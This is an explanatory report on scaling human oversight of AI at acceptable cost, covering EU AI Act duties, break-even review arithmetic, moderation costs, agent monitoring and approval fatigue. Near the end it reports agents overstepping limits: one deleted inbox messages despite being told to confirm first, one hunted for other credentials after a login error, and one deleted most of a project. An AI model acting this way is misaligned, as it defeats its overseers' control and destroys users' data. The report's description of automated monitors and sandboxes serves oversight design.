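# Scaling human oversight of AI systems at acceptable cost

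## What human oversight of AI is and what it is meant to achieve

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring what the system does and intervening to reduce the harm its use can cause. Hospitals use AI to read scans, employers to rank applicants and banks to score borrowers, and a wrong output can harm someone's health or lose them a job or a loan. Oversight lets a person notice the wrong output and do something about it. In this report, a reviewer is a person who checks single outputs or actions of an AI system and can correct or stop them.

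The problem of supervising automated systems predates AI, and researchers have studied it for decades in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. AI adds volume, because an organisation can run more copies of a model far faster than it can hire and train people able to judge the model's work. It can give the same reviewers more cases, which leaves less attention for each one, or hire in proportion, which removes much of the saving that justified the AI system. The organisation therefore needs to know how much human checking it can afford and how little would still be effective.

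### A working definition

In the summer of 2025, specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out what oversight of AI should consist of. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

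"Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the role, train the overseer and give them a place in the organisation, so a colleague who happens to spot a mistake is not an overseer. "Sufficiently" means that some risk will remain, which matters to anyone with a budget. Under the definition, oversight has to meet economic as well as regulatory requirements.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, places the overseer outside the normal decision process. The system would run without this person, who can intervene but does not take part in every case. A clerk who must approve each output before it takes effect is part of the process, and a clerk who approves everything provides no meaningful oversight. Gaube and colleagues are less strict. They treat overseer and user as roles that one person can hold together, so a radiologist who works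 with a diagnostic tool can also oversee it.

### Aims and layers

Their main example is a tool that looks for acute haemorrhage, or sudden bleeding, in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review what it flags and decide on treatment, often under time pressure. The main risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary intervention.

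The least demanding aim of overseeing an AI tool that reads medical scans is handover, where a radiologist takes over when the tool breaks down or meets a scan it can't handle. This works only if the radiologist knows enough about the situation at that moment to take over safely. Error detection is harder, because the tool keeps running and produces a report that looks normal but is wrong. Someone has to notice the error, decide whether to override the report, and have a working correction available.

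The most ambitious aim is synergy, where radiologist and tool together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, the radiologist has to correct the wrong reports and leave the right ones unchanged. Every false override, in which a reviewer changes a correct output to a wrong one, reduces the gain. The choice of aim affects cost, because a radiologist on call may be enough for handover, whereas error detection needs somebody to read reports that nobody has yet flagged.

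Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what people watch and how quickly they act.

| Layer | Who acts in the head-scan example | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | The AI-generated report for one patient | Correct or override the report |
| Systemic | System designer, clinical safety officer | Error patterns over many scans, and drift (a change in the model's accuracy over time) | Retrain or redesign the tool, or change how staff use it |
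| Compliance | Hospital compliance officer | Patient reports, read against legal and contractual duties | Order the retraining of the model |

The layers depend on one another. A radiologist who keeps correcting the same kind of mistake can report the pattern, and the clinical lead can then suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor. A governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The layers also scale differently, because real-time work grows with every scan, while a safety officer who reads aggregate figures can cover many more scans with little extra effort. However, systemic oversight mostly prevents future harm and does not help patients already affected by a wrong report.

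This framework comes from expert discussion. Gaube and colleagues tried it out by having co-authors with the relevant expertise fill in a documentation template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. That shows the categories are usable, but nobody has yet shown that organisations which adopt the framework catch more errors.

### Effective reviewers and effective systems

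An oversight programme can do well or badly on both human effectiveness and system effectiveness. Human effectiveness is how well reviewers find and correct errors without overturning correct outputs. System effectiveness is the accuracy, speed and volume of work that the AI system and its oversight achieve together.

Reviewers can do their job very well and still barely improve the accuracy of an organisation's output. Suppose they correct nine in ten of the wrong outputs they see, but see only one case in ten, picked at random. They then remove only about 9% of all errors.

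Human oversight is effective only under certain conditions, which a budget cut can unintentionally remove. Reviewers have to receive the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. They then need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a feasible way to intervene.

The hiring case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* shows how too little time can weaken oversight. An employer uses an AI system to score recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 per cent fit. The system first transcribes the applicant's speech. Poor audio makes the transcript less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. A hiring manager is supposed to judge whether each applicant's score is usable, helped by a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad sound. Gaube and colleagues identify a risk that the manager will miss unsuitable scores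 because there are many applicants and little time to review them. An employer that cuts the time per applicant to save money still has a reviewer, but the scores are no longer properly checked. Adding a second overseer may not help, because when the researchers wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk that responsibility would become unclear between two designated people.

Air traffic control shows the opposite failure. AI tools there predict aircraft paths, warn of conflicts and recommend new routes, which controllers accept, modify or override. Suppose an air traffic service saves on staff by sending the recommendations for several sectors to one senior controller. That controller might judge each recommendation as well as the larger team did, so human effectiveness, case by case, would look unchanged. But system effectiveness would fall, because decisions would come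 later and aircraft cannot stop in mid-air to wait for them. Flights would run late, and a correct decision would have no value if it arrived after the conflict.

### Checking before, during and after

The other basic choice is when oversight happens. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes between oversight during a system's design, while it is running, and when someone inspects it later. At run time, the overseer is typically either a subject expert who can judge whether an output is accurate or a specialist trained to detect AI failures.

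A person can oversee a system in use by reviewing an action before it happens, monitoring the system while it acts, or checking the results afterwards. Automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes, another of the template cases, uses all three. At mealtimes the system recommends a dose, which the user can accept or override before it delivers any insulin. Between meals and overnight the system adjusts background insulin by itself, but alarms warn of dangerous glucose levels and the user can suspend the automation. Later, clinicians review the stored data for recurring problems, such as high glucose after meals, and change the settings.

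Reviewing each action before it happens gives the best chance of preventing harm, but it makes every action wait for a person. Monitoring lets the work continue, but it depends on the person staying alert through long uneventful stretches and having enough time to intervene between the warning and the harm. Checking afterwards can cover a sample of cases at a pace that suits the staff. It comes too late for the case being checked unless someone can still reverse the decision, which is possible for a rejected job application but not for an insulin dose.

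### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including certain systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, shares this duty with the deployer, which uses it.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the assigned overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

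- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too heavily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

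The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. It must report serious incidents immediately. In most cases, it must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which also helps anyone who checks decisions afterwards.

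Article 14 sets a number of reviewers in only one situation. A deployer of a remote biometric identification system, which identifies people at a distance by features such as their faces, may not act on an identification until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law considers it disproportionate, and that exception could cover much of the technology's use. The two-person check also fits poorly with the strict definition in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, because both verifiers are a necessary part of the decision, yet their work comes under the Act's article on human oversight. For an organisation planning its own programme, the more useful test is whether the people who approve an action can actually refuse it.

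As of October 2026 none of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both in July 2026. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review describes as including AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure;
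- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The earlier date would therefore apply to the interview-scoring system, and the later one would probably apply to a head-scan tool that counts as a medical device. The legislators' reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, and the prospect of significantly higher implementation costs.

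The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it changed some related rules. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. This power does not cover Article 26. A provider may also keep selling a type and model of system that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, without additional obligations, as long as its design does not change. Some older systems may therefore remain on sale without the oversight features that Article 14 requires of new ones. The Omnibus also weakened the general duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 still requires people assigned to oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence and training.

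### What the law leaves to the organisation

Neither article sets a review rate (the share of cases that go to a person) or a minimum time per case. Article 14 calls for measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A provider's instructions can narrow the deployer's choice, for example by specifying that a clinician must confirm every positive finding. Otherwise, the deployer decides the review rate and the time per case.

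That is a large decision. A bank could have staff read every refused loan application, one in fifty, or none while a risk team watches the error figures, and could try to argue in each case that its oversight was commensurate. The argument would be weakest if reviewers had no power to change a decision, since Article 26 explicitly requires authority. It is harder to say how a regulator would judge a bank whose reviewers had that power but only forty seconds per file. "Necessary support" arguably includes time, but the text does not say so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluation.

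### Why agents raise the volume

Most of the examples so far involve one output per case, such as a score, a report or a recommended dose. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task through a series of steps, which might include searching records, writing to a customer, changing a database entry and issuing a payment. Each step can go wrong. If an organisation gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and each takes 30 steps, there are 30,000 steps a person might check, rather than 1,000 outputs, for the same amount of finished work.

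Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 26% of 30-step tasks will contain at least one. This figure is only a rough guide because real errors are seldom independent. A wrong record found at step three, for example, can spoil everything after it. Reviewing only the finished task means less reading, but the reviewer may miss a mistake that left no trace in the result, or discover one only after the payment has gone out. If the reviewer follows every step instead, they may do much of the job that the agent was supposed to take over.

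Oversight is also harder when several agents work together, because their interaction can produce behaviour that people cannot explain from any single agent's record. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight, the main concern of their framework, may be infeasible for such systems. They suggest that these systems may also need containment, in which people set limits before deployment on what the agents can do.

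## Working out what oversight costs and what it saves

EU law mostly leaves the review rate and the time per case to the deployer, so each organisation has to work out what its own reviews cost and what they save. Reviewers' wages are the easiest cost to calculate. Other costs come out of different budgets or go unrecorded, and they can determine whether a review is worth having.

### What an organisation pays for

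Some costs hardly change with the number of cases, such as those of software for viewing and correcting cases, written procedures, training, and audits of the reviewers' work. If these fixed costs come to €2,000 per working day, an office that reviews 10,000 cases a day pays 20 cents per review for them, and an office that reviews 500 pays €4. Halving the number of reviews therefore saves less than half the budget.

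Each case also adds the cost of the reviewer's time, based on the full hourly cost of employing that person, and the price of any automated check by a second model.

Oversight budgets often leave out delay. While a case waits for a reviewer, a customer may be waiting for a payment or a programmer for permission to release code. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, human code review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose a change to a program used to take eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, two of them for review, and even instant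 writing would save only one more hour.

Turnover and idle time are also easy to overlook. If it costs €6,000 to recruit and train a reviewer who completes 12,000 reviews before leaving, turnover adds 50 cents to each review. An office that keeps enough reviewers for its busiest days also has to pay them on quiet ones. If they spend 80% of their paid time on reviews, six minutes of reviewing costs about €5.63 rather than €4.50.

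The review budget doesn't include losses from false overrides. Each loss looks like any other error unless someone traces it back to the reviewer.

### When a review pays

An organisation can combine most of these costs in one inequality. It needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the output is wrong;
- k, the cost of one review;
- L, the loss when a wrong output takes effect;
- d, the detection rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs shown to reviewers that they correct;
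- f, the false-override rate, meaning the share of correct outputs shown to reviewers that they change to wrong ones.

A review prevents a loss when the output is wrong and the reviewer corrects it, so the expected saving is pdL. The organisation pays k whatever happens. It also suffers a new loss when the output was correct and the reviewer spoils it, which adds an expected (1 − p)fL. The review pays when the saving exceeds the costs:

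pdL > k + (1 − p)fL

Moving the terms that contain p to the left gives p(d + f)L > k + fL, and therefore:

p > (k + fL) / ((d + f)L)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of error. If reviewers caught every error and introduced none, it would fall to k/L. A €5 review of a decision that could cost €100 if wrong would then pay for itself whenever the chance of error was above 5%.

Even if reviews cost nothing, false overrides would keep the break-even chance from falling below f/(d + f), because below that level reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. A reviewer who was useful when an AI system made many mistakes can therefore make the results worse once the system improves and makes very few, even if the reviewer works exactly as well as before.

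The formula assumes that a missed error and a false override cost the same. An organisation can use separate figures where the costs differ, as they might if wrongly refusing a claim did more harm than wrongly paying one.

### The claims office

Consider a hypothetical claims office where an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong. A review takes six minutes, which costs €4.50 at €45 an hour. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. Each wrong decision that takes effect costs the office €150 on average.

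Reviewing a decision breaks even when its chance of being wrong is (4.50 + 1.50) / (0.81 × 150), or about 4.9%. The average decision has a 4% chance of being wrong, so reviewing every decision loses money.

| Per day | No review | Every decision reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI system that take effect | 400 | 80 |
| Errors introduced by reviewers | 0 | 96 |
| Loss from wrong decisions | €60,000 | €26,400 |
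| Cost of review | €0 | €45,000 |
| Total | €60,000 | €71,400 |

Full review takes 1,000 hours of work a day and cuts wrong decisions from 400 to 176, but it leaves the office €11,400 a day worse off than no review would.

Review would have looked worthwhile if judged by the cost per error caught, which is the total cost of review divided by the number of errors corrected. Reviewers correct 320 errors for €45,000, or €141 each, which is less than the €150 loss avoided. But they also introduce 96 errors through false overrides, so the net reduction is only 224 errors, at €201 each. An office that reports cost per error caught should therefore also report false overrides.

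The result also depends on what full review is compared with. Suppose clerks used to decide each claim themselves, which took 20 minutes and cost €15 a claim. Using the AI system with full review would then save €105,000 a day in staff time, before the cost of running the system. A manager could truthfully report that saving even if the office was losing €11,400 a day compared with using the AI system unreviewed. The office needs the first comparison to decide whether to adopt the AI system with full review, and the second to decide whether full review is worth adding.

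The office can also review decisions selectively. Some are much more likely to be wrong than the 4% average, and sending a person only those with more than a 4.9% chance of error can turn the loss into a gain.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table halves and doubles each input in turn while the others stay the same. The detection rate cannot double from 80%, so its upper value is 100%. Each amount is the daily gain or loss from reviewing everything, compared with no review.

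| Input | Starting value | Result at the lower value | Result at the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 4% | −€35,700 at 2% | +€37,200 at 8% |
| Cost of a review | €4.50 | +€11,100 at €2.25 | −€56,400 at €9 |
| Loss per error | €150 | −€28,200 at €75 | +€22,200 at €300 |
| Detection rate | 80% | −€35,400 at 40% | +€600 at 100% |
| False-override rate | 1% | −€4,200 at 0.5% | −€25,800 at 2% |

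The chance of error and the cost of a review affect the result most. Better detection helps little. Even if reviewers caught every error, the office would gain only €600 a day, because it would still pay for 10,000 reviews and have 96 false overrides. A false-override rate of 5% would lead to a daily loss of €69,000. The rate seems the least important factor only because it starts so low.

The table's saving from halving the time per review assumes that reviewers do as well with three minutes as with six. If the false-override rate stays at 1%, the shorter review saves money overall only if the detection rate stays above about 62%. The hiring manager with too many interview scores to check is an example of how such a saving can fail. Other measures, such as higher pay to sustain reviewers' effort, raise the cost of a review in the hope of better detection.

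The office can calculate the cost of a review from its payroll, but it cannot know its error rate, detection rate or false-override rate unless someone establishes the right answer for a sample of cases. Small mistakes in these estimates can reverse the decision. If the true error rate were 5% instead of 4%, the daily loss of €11,400 would become a gain of €750.

The calculation also assesses each review separately, so it undervalues reviews that expose a recurring fault. Suppose reviewers notice that 50 of the 400 daily errors come from one form that the system misreads, and the developers fix the fault. The office then avoids €7,500 of losses a day without further review of those claims. For this reason alone, a small amount of review can be worthwhile even where the individual reviews do not pay for themselves.

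### The European Commission's estimate

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of its proposed AI Act put the cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for the user of a high-risk system, or about a tenth of one full-time job. A table in the assessment gives a more exact figure of €7,764.

The Commission used a standard cost model, which estimates the hours each required activity takes and multiplies them by an hourly wage. The wage was Eurostat's figure for the information and communication sector, and the hours were for an average AI system in an average firm. The Commission called the results a theoretical maximum because the model assumes that firms don't yet meet any of the requirements. A firm that already met a requirement would have no extra cost for it.

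At the claims office's rate, €7,764 would pay for about 1,725 reviews a year, fewer than a fifth of one day's decisions. A tenth of a job might be enough to watch aggregate error figures or to oversee a system with a few outputs a day, but not to read every output of a busy system. Using a single wage is another weakness, since the overseer might be a junior clerk in one firm and a radiologist in another.

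The Commission estimated that the requirements for high-risk systems would cost at most €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It noted that this total excluded human oversight because the user pays for it. The supplier's costs for data, documentation and information came to about €10,800 per system, and the Commission treated them as fixed. The user pays for oversight every year, so by the second year it would have cost more than those three items together.

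ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that critics disputed whether the wider calculation should include quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to show that it meets a standard. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included these systems in his own estimate. They cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Commission staff replied that counting them would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had them.

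Suppose a claims office that deploys an AI system already employs a quality team to check a sample of decisions. When deciding whether to add review, the office should count only the cost of the extra hours. Its budget should include the whole team, because the office still has to pay them.

### Human and AI moderation compared

Researchers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, have measured what content moderation costs when people do it and when AI systems do it. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to decide, from at most the first 60 seconds, whether each video contained a particular kind of risky material: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; or children's content, which some advertisers must avoid.

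The table uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that belong in the category) with recall (the share of videos in the category that the reviewer flags). A perfect score is 1.

| Who labelled the videos | F1 score | Total cost | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | $974 | 65 cents |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.91 | $28 | 2 cents |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | $25 | 2 cents |
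| GPT-4o | 0.87 | $419 | 28 cents |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.86 | $459 | 31 cents |

Human reviewers cost about 35 times as much as Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the cheapest of the best-scoring models, but made fewer mistakes. The precision and recall figures imply roughly 40 wrong labels for the human reviewers and 160 for the model. The extra $946 for human work therefore avoided about 120 mistakes, at about $8 each. That is a good price if a mistake puts a children's video next to an advertisement for spirits and the advertiser cancels its contract, but not if it only removes one harmless video from a pool of millions.

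The models behind these figures are now old. The human score comes from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the reviewers' labels, so it partly reflects agreement within one firm. Levi and colleagues also calculated the human cost as review time multiplied by an hourly rate, which leaves out recruitment, supervision, idle time and the harm that disturbing videos can do to reviewers. The reviewers labelled the videos from scratch, whereas someone checking a model's label might work faster or might simply accept it.

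The cost of a review relative to the cost of a mistake varies widely between kinds of work. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on when a moderation model should pass a case to a person, uses a baseline in which a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, and tests ratios from 40% to 90%. At 65 cents a review, the baseline would put the cost of a mistake at about a dollar. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer would be worth using only for cases with more than a 64% chance of a mistake. In the claims office, a review costs 3% as much as a mistake, so the sensible review rate could be far higher. An organisation that copies another's review rate without comparing this ratio could review far too many cases or far too few.

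The price of AI checks also varies. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compares what it costs to have different models refine the instructions for labelling text. On one collection of biomedical texts, a round of refinement cost $1.73 with GPT-5, 10 cents with Gemini and about 6 cents with DeepSeek. DeepSeek took 15 minutes, while the others took about nine or ten. The paper still finds that specialised human experts produce the best annotations.

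### The cost of overseeing agents

With an AI agent, the cost per case is harder to define because one task contains many actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how people divide the work, based on about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model sorted each session into one of nine activities, including orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines. At most about 5% of sessions were mainly for managing other agents, since that figure also includes sessions for testing code.

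That figure does not measure how much time people spend on oversight. People also check the agent's work in sessions meant mainly for writing or fixing code. The analysis also excludes automated runs with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

In the same data, a typical session had about four turns, and each user instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average. At 240 words a minute, reading one turn in full would take ten minutes and cost €7.50 at the claims office's hourly rate, so a four-turn session would cost €30. Users with expert knowledge of the task got more than five times as much text per instruction as novices did, so the people best able to judge the output also had the most to read.

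Two equally accurate agents can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent searches a patient's record to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states its confidence. An oversight policy then determines which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

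Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%. In an office that makes 10,000 decisions a day and pays €4.50 per review, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews a day than Sonnet 5, at an extra cost of €4,320. A buyer who compared only accuracy and the price of running the model would miss this difference. However, 76% is a low target for clinical work, and the gap might be different at a higher one.

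Anthropic's monitoring of its own research agents relies far more on machines. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 the monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

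Even if each of those 50 transcripts took four hours to read, reading them would take 200 hours a week. Reading all 100,000 would take 10,000 hours at six minutes each, and careful reading would take much longer. Most of the cost is therefore probably in building and running the automated checks. Mint gives neither the price of these checks nor the number of harmful actions they miss, so these figures are not enough to judge whether the arrangement is good value.

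### Harm to rights and safety

The claims office's €150 is its own average loss per wrong decision. It excludes harm to claimants, such as being unable to pay the rent after a claim is wrongly refused. Full review breaks even when the loss per error reaches about €201, so if the harm to claimants averages more than €51 per wrong decision, society gains from full review even though the office loses money on it. An office that counts only its own losses will therefore tend to buy too little oversight.

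Rare, severe harm is difficult to include in an average. Suppose one in every 10,000 wrong decisions causes €1 million of harm. That adds €100 to the average loss per error and would turn the office's result into a gain of €11,000 a day. Yet an analyst who estimated the average from 300 past errors would almost certainly find no such case.

An average error rate also does not show who the errors affect. The employer in the interview-scoring example might have a low error rate overall but a high one for applicants whose first language is not English. If it used only the overall rate, it could conclude that no scores were worth reviewing. Even if it used the rate for each group, it is doubtful that savings on other applicants could justify leaving one group with unreliable scores. Some harm also cannot be undone with money. Compensation may make up for a late payment, but it cannot restore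 the health of someone whose brain bleed was missed.

For high-risk systems, the law will also limit what an organisation may decide on cost alone. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act lists human oversight among the requirements that should make these systems safe, transparent and reliable. The break-even formula can help a deployer decide where to use its reviewers, but the deployer would still have its duties under Article 26 even if the result were negative.

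Some effects of oversight never appear in any organisation's accounts, and these can favour more oversight or less. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* treats the cost of compliance as an important first step, but adds that an analysis which ends there cannot show the effects on consumers' trust, on the prices they pay or on small firms. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission had not counted the small firms that might avoid AI because compliance was too expensive. Patients also lose out if a hospital goes without a useful diagnostic tool because it cannot afford the oversight.

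An organisation can avoid putting a price on every harm by setting a limit on harm and looking for the cheapest way to stay within it. In their framework, Chatrath and colleagues choose the oversight policy with the lowest operating cost, including human review, among those that reach a required level of reliability. They then test it on cases they did not use to choose it. An organisation can add a separate limit on severe failures, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. Setting a limit still requires a judgment about acceptable harm, but people can debate it openly without first agreeing what an injury is worth in euros.

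Suppose the claims office set a limit of 1% on wrong decisions. Reviewing every claim would still leave 176 wrong decisions out of 10,000, or about 1.8%. To meet the limit, the office would have to cut false overrides from 1% to about 0.2%, improve the AI system, or stop sending reviewers the claims that the system has almost certainly decided correctly.

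## Deciding which actions a person must approve

The claims office reviewed only one kind of decision, so it could use one average loss for every case. An AI agent takes many kinds of action. A mistake might be harmless, as when the agent searches the wrong folder, or do lasting harm, as when it sends a medical file to a stranger. An organisation therefore has to decide for each kind of action whether the agent must ask a person first. Experience with coding agents suggests that people soon stop reading the requests if the agent asks every time.

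### Approval fatigue

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accept 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue: people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

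Most requests are probably for harmless routine commands, so the acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The finding needs independent confirmation because the testers had no projects of their own at risk and Anthropic used the result to promote a classifier that approves actions in the user's place.

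A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Requiring approval for every action can lead some users to turn off the requests altogether.

Experienced users approve fewer steps in advance and step in when they see something wrong. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The figures don't show how much harm these interruptions prevented.

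Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who runs three or four sessions at once without approving each step. He returns to manual approval when the work could affect other teams.

The consequences of an error are a better basis for deciding whether to automate an action than the fact that staff always approve it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

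### A procedure for sorting actions

An organisation can list what its agent does and answer five questions about each action:

1. What does it change? "Send an email" is too broad a category if it covers both a meeting reminder and the refusal of a claim.
2. Does a law, a contract or the provider's instructions require a person to decide? If so, the action needs prior approval even where the approval costs more than it saves.
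3. How much harm could a mistake do, and to whom?
4. Can someone undo the effect, and how quickly?
5. How long can the action wait?

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) adds two useful factors to reversibility for judging an action's severity: whether the action affects other people or shared systems, and whether it gives someone lasting access.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), reversibility matters most because it limits an error to the expense of undoing it. The organisation has to judge whether an action is reversible by its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file on one's own computer does not retract a version already released to the public. Compensating for an action is also weaker than reversing it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which sorts agent actions into five classes by how people can recover from them, notes that an action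 can cause serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

Some actions have to be taken before a person could properly review them. If a competent person needs five minutes to judge an action that has to be taken within one minute, the organisation must either automate the action within limits or prevent the agent from taking it.

The answers lead to one of the following treatments.

| Treatment | When it fits | What it costs in usefulness |
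|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Serious harm that is hard to undo, or a legal duty | Work stops until someone answers |
| Delay with a right to stop | Moderate harm that is hard to undo later, and no urgency | Correct actions are late too |
| Later check | Limited harm that someone can still undo | Errors stand until the check |
| Fixed rule that allows the action | Little harm, or harm that a limit keeps small | Some errors go unnoticed |
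| Fixed rule that forbids the action | Harm too great to risk, or no time for a review it would need | The agent can't do it even when it would help |

A delay protects people only if someone looks at the waiting actions. Otherwise it is an automatic approval that arrives late.

The categories also need the right amount of detail. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. Financial firms can start from the twelve classes in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which treats a draft as fully reversible, a case note as reversible, closing a case as only partly reversible, and a message to a customer as hard to reverse.

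### Limits and undo functions in place of approvals

An organisation can often make an action safe enough that nobody has to approve it, for example by using a spending limit to cap the loss. Suppose 2% of an agent's payments are wrong, and a two-minute check costs €1.50 and catches 80% of the wrong ones. Ignoring false overrides, the check saves 1.6% of the payment on average, so it pays for itself only on payments above about €94. If the organisation usually recovers half of a wrong payment, the threshold doubles to about €188. The organisation could reasonably let the agent make payments of up to €200 each without approval, up to a total of €1,000 a day. On a busy day, some correct payments would have to wait until someone raised the daily limit.

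If an agent's permissions are narrow, nobody has to approve the actions they block. The software has to enforce these permissions, because an agent might not follow a written instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it still began deleting messages from her inbox. Agents may also look for a way around a restriction. Anthropic logged an incident in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Narrow permissions also make the agent fail at legitimate tasks that nobody foresaw, so someone has to keep adjusting its access.

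Sandboxes confine the agent to an area where its mistakes can do less damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that sandboxes were often too strict for legitimate work. They blocked software tests and builds, and users were repeatedly asked to let the failed commands run outside the sandbox, which pushed them to disable it. A sandbox also leaves the files inside it exposed. One user of Cursor, a coding tool, turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

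Undo functions interfere less with the work. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds all an agent's changes in a temporary layer. The agent can inspect and reverse what each command did, and the user accepts or rejects the remaining changes together at the end. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and made fewer requests to the user.

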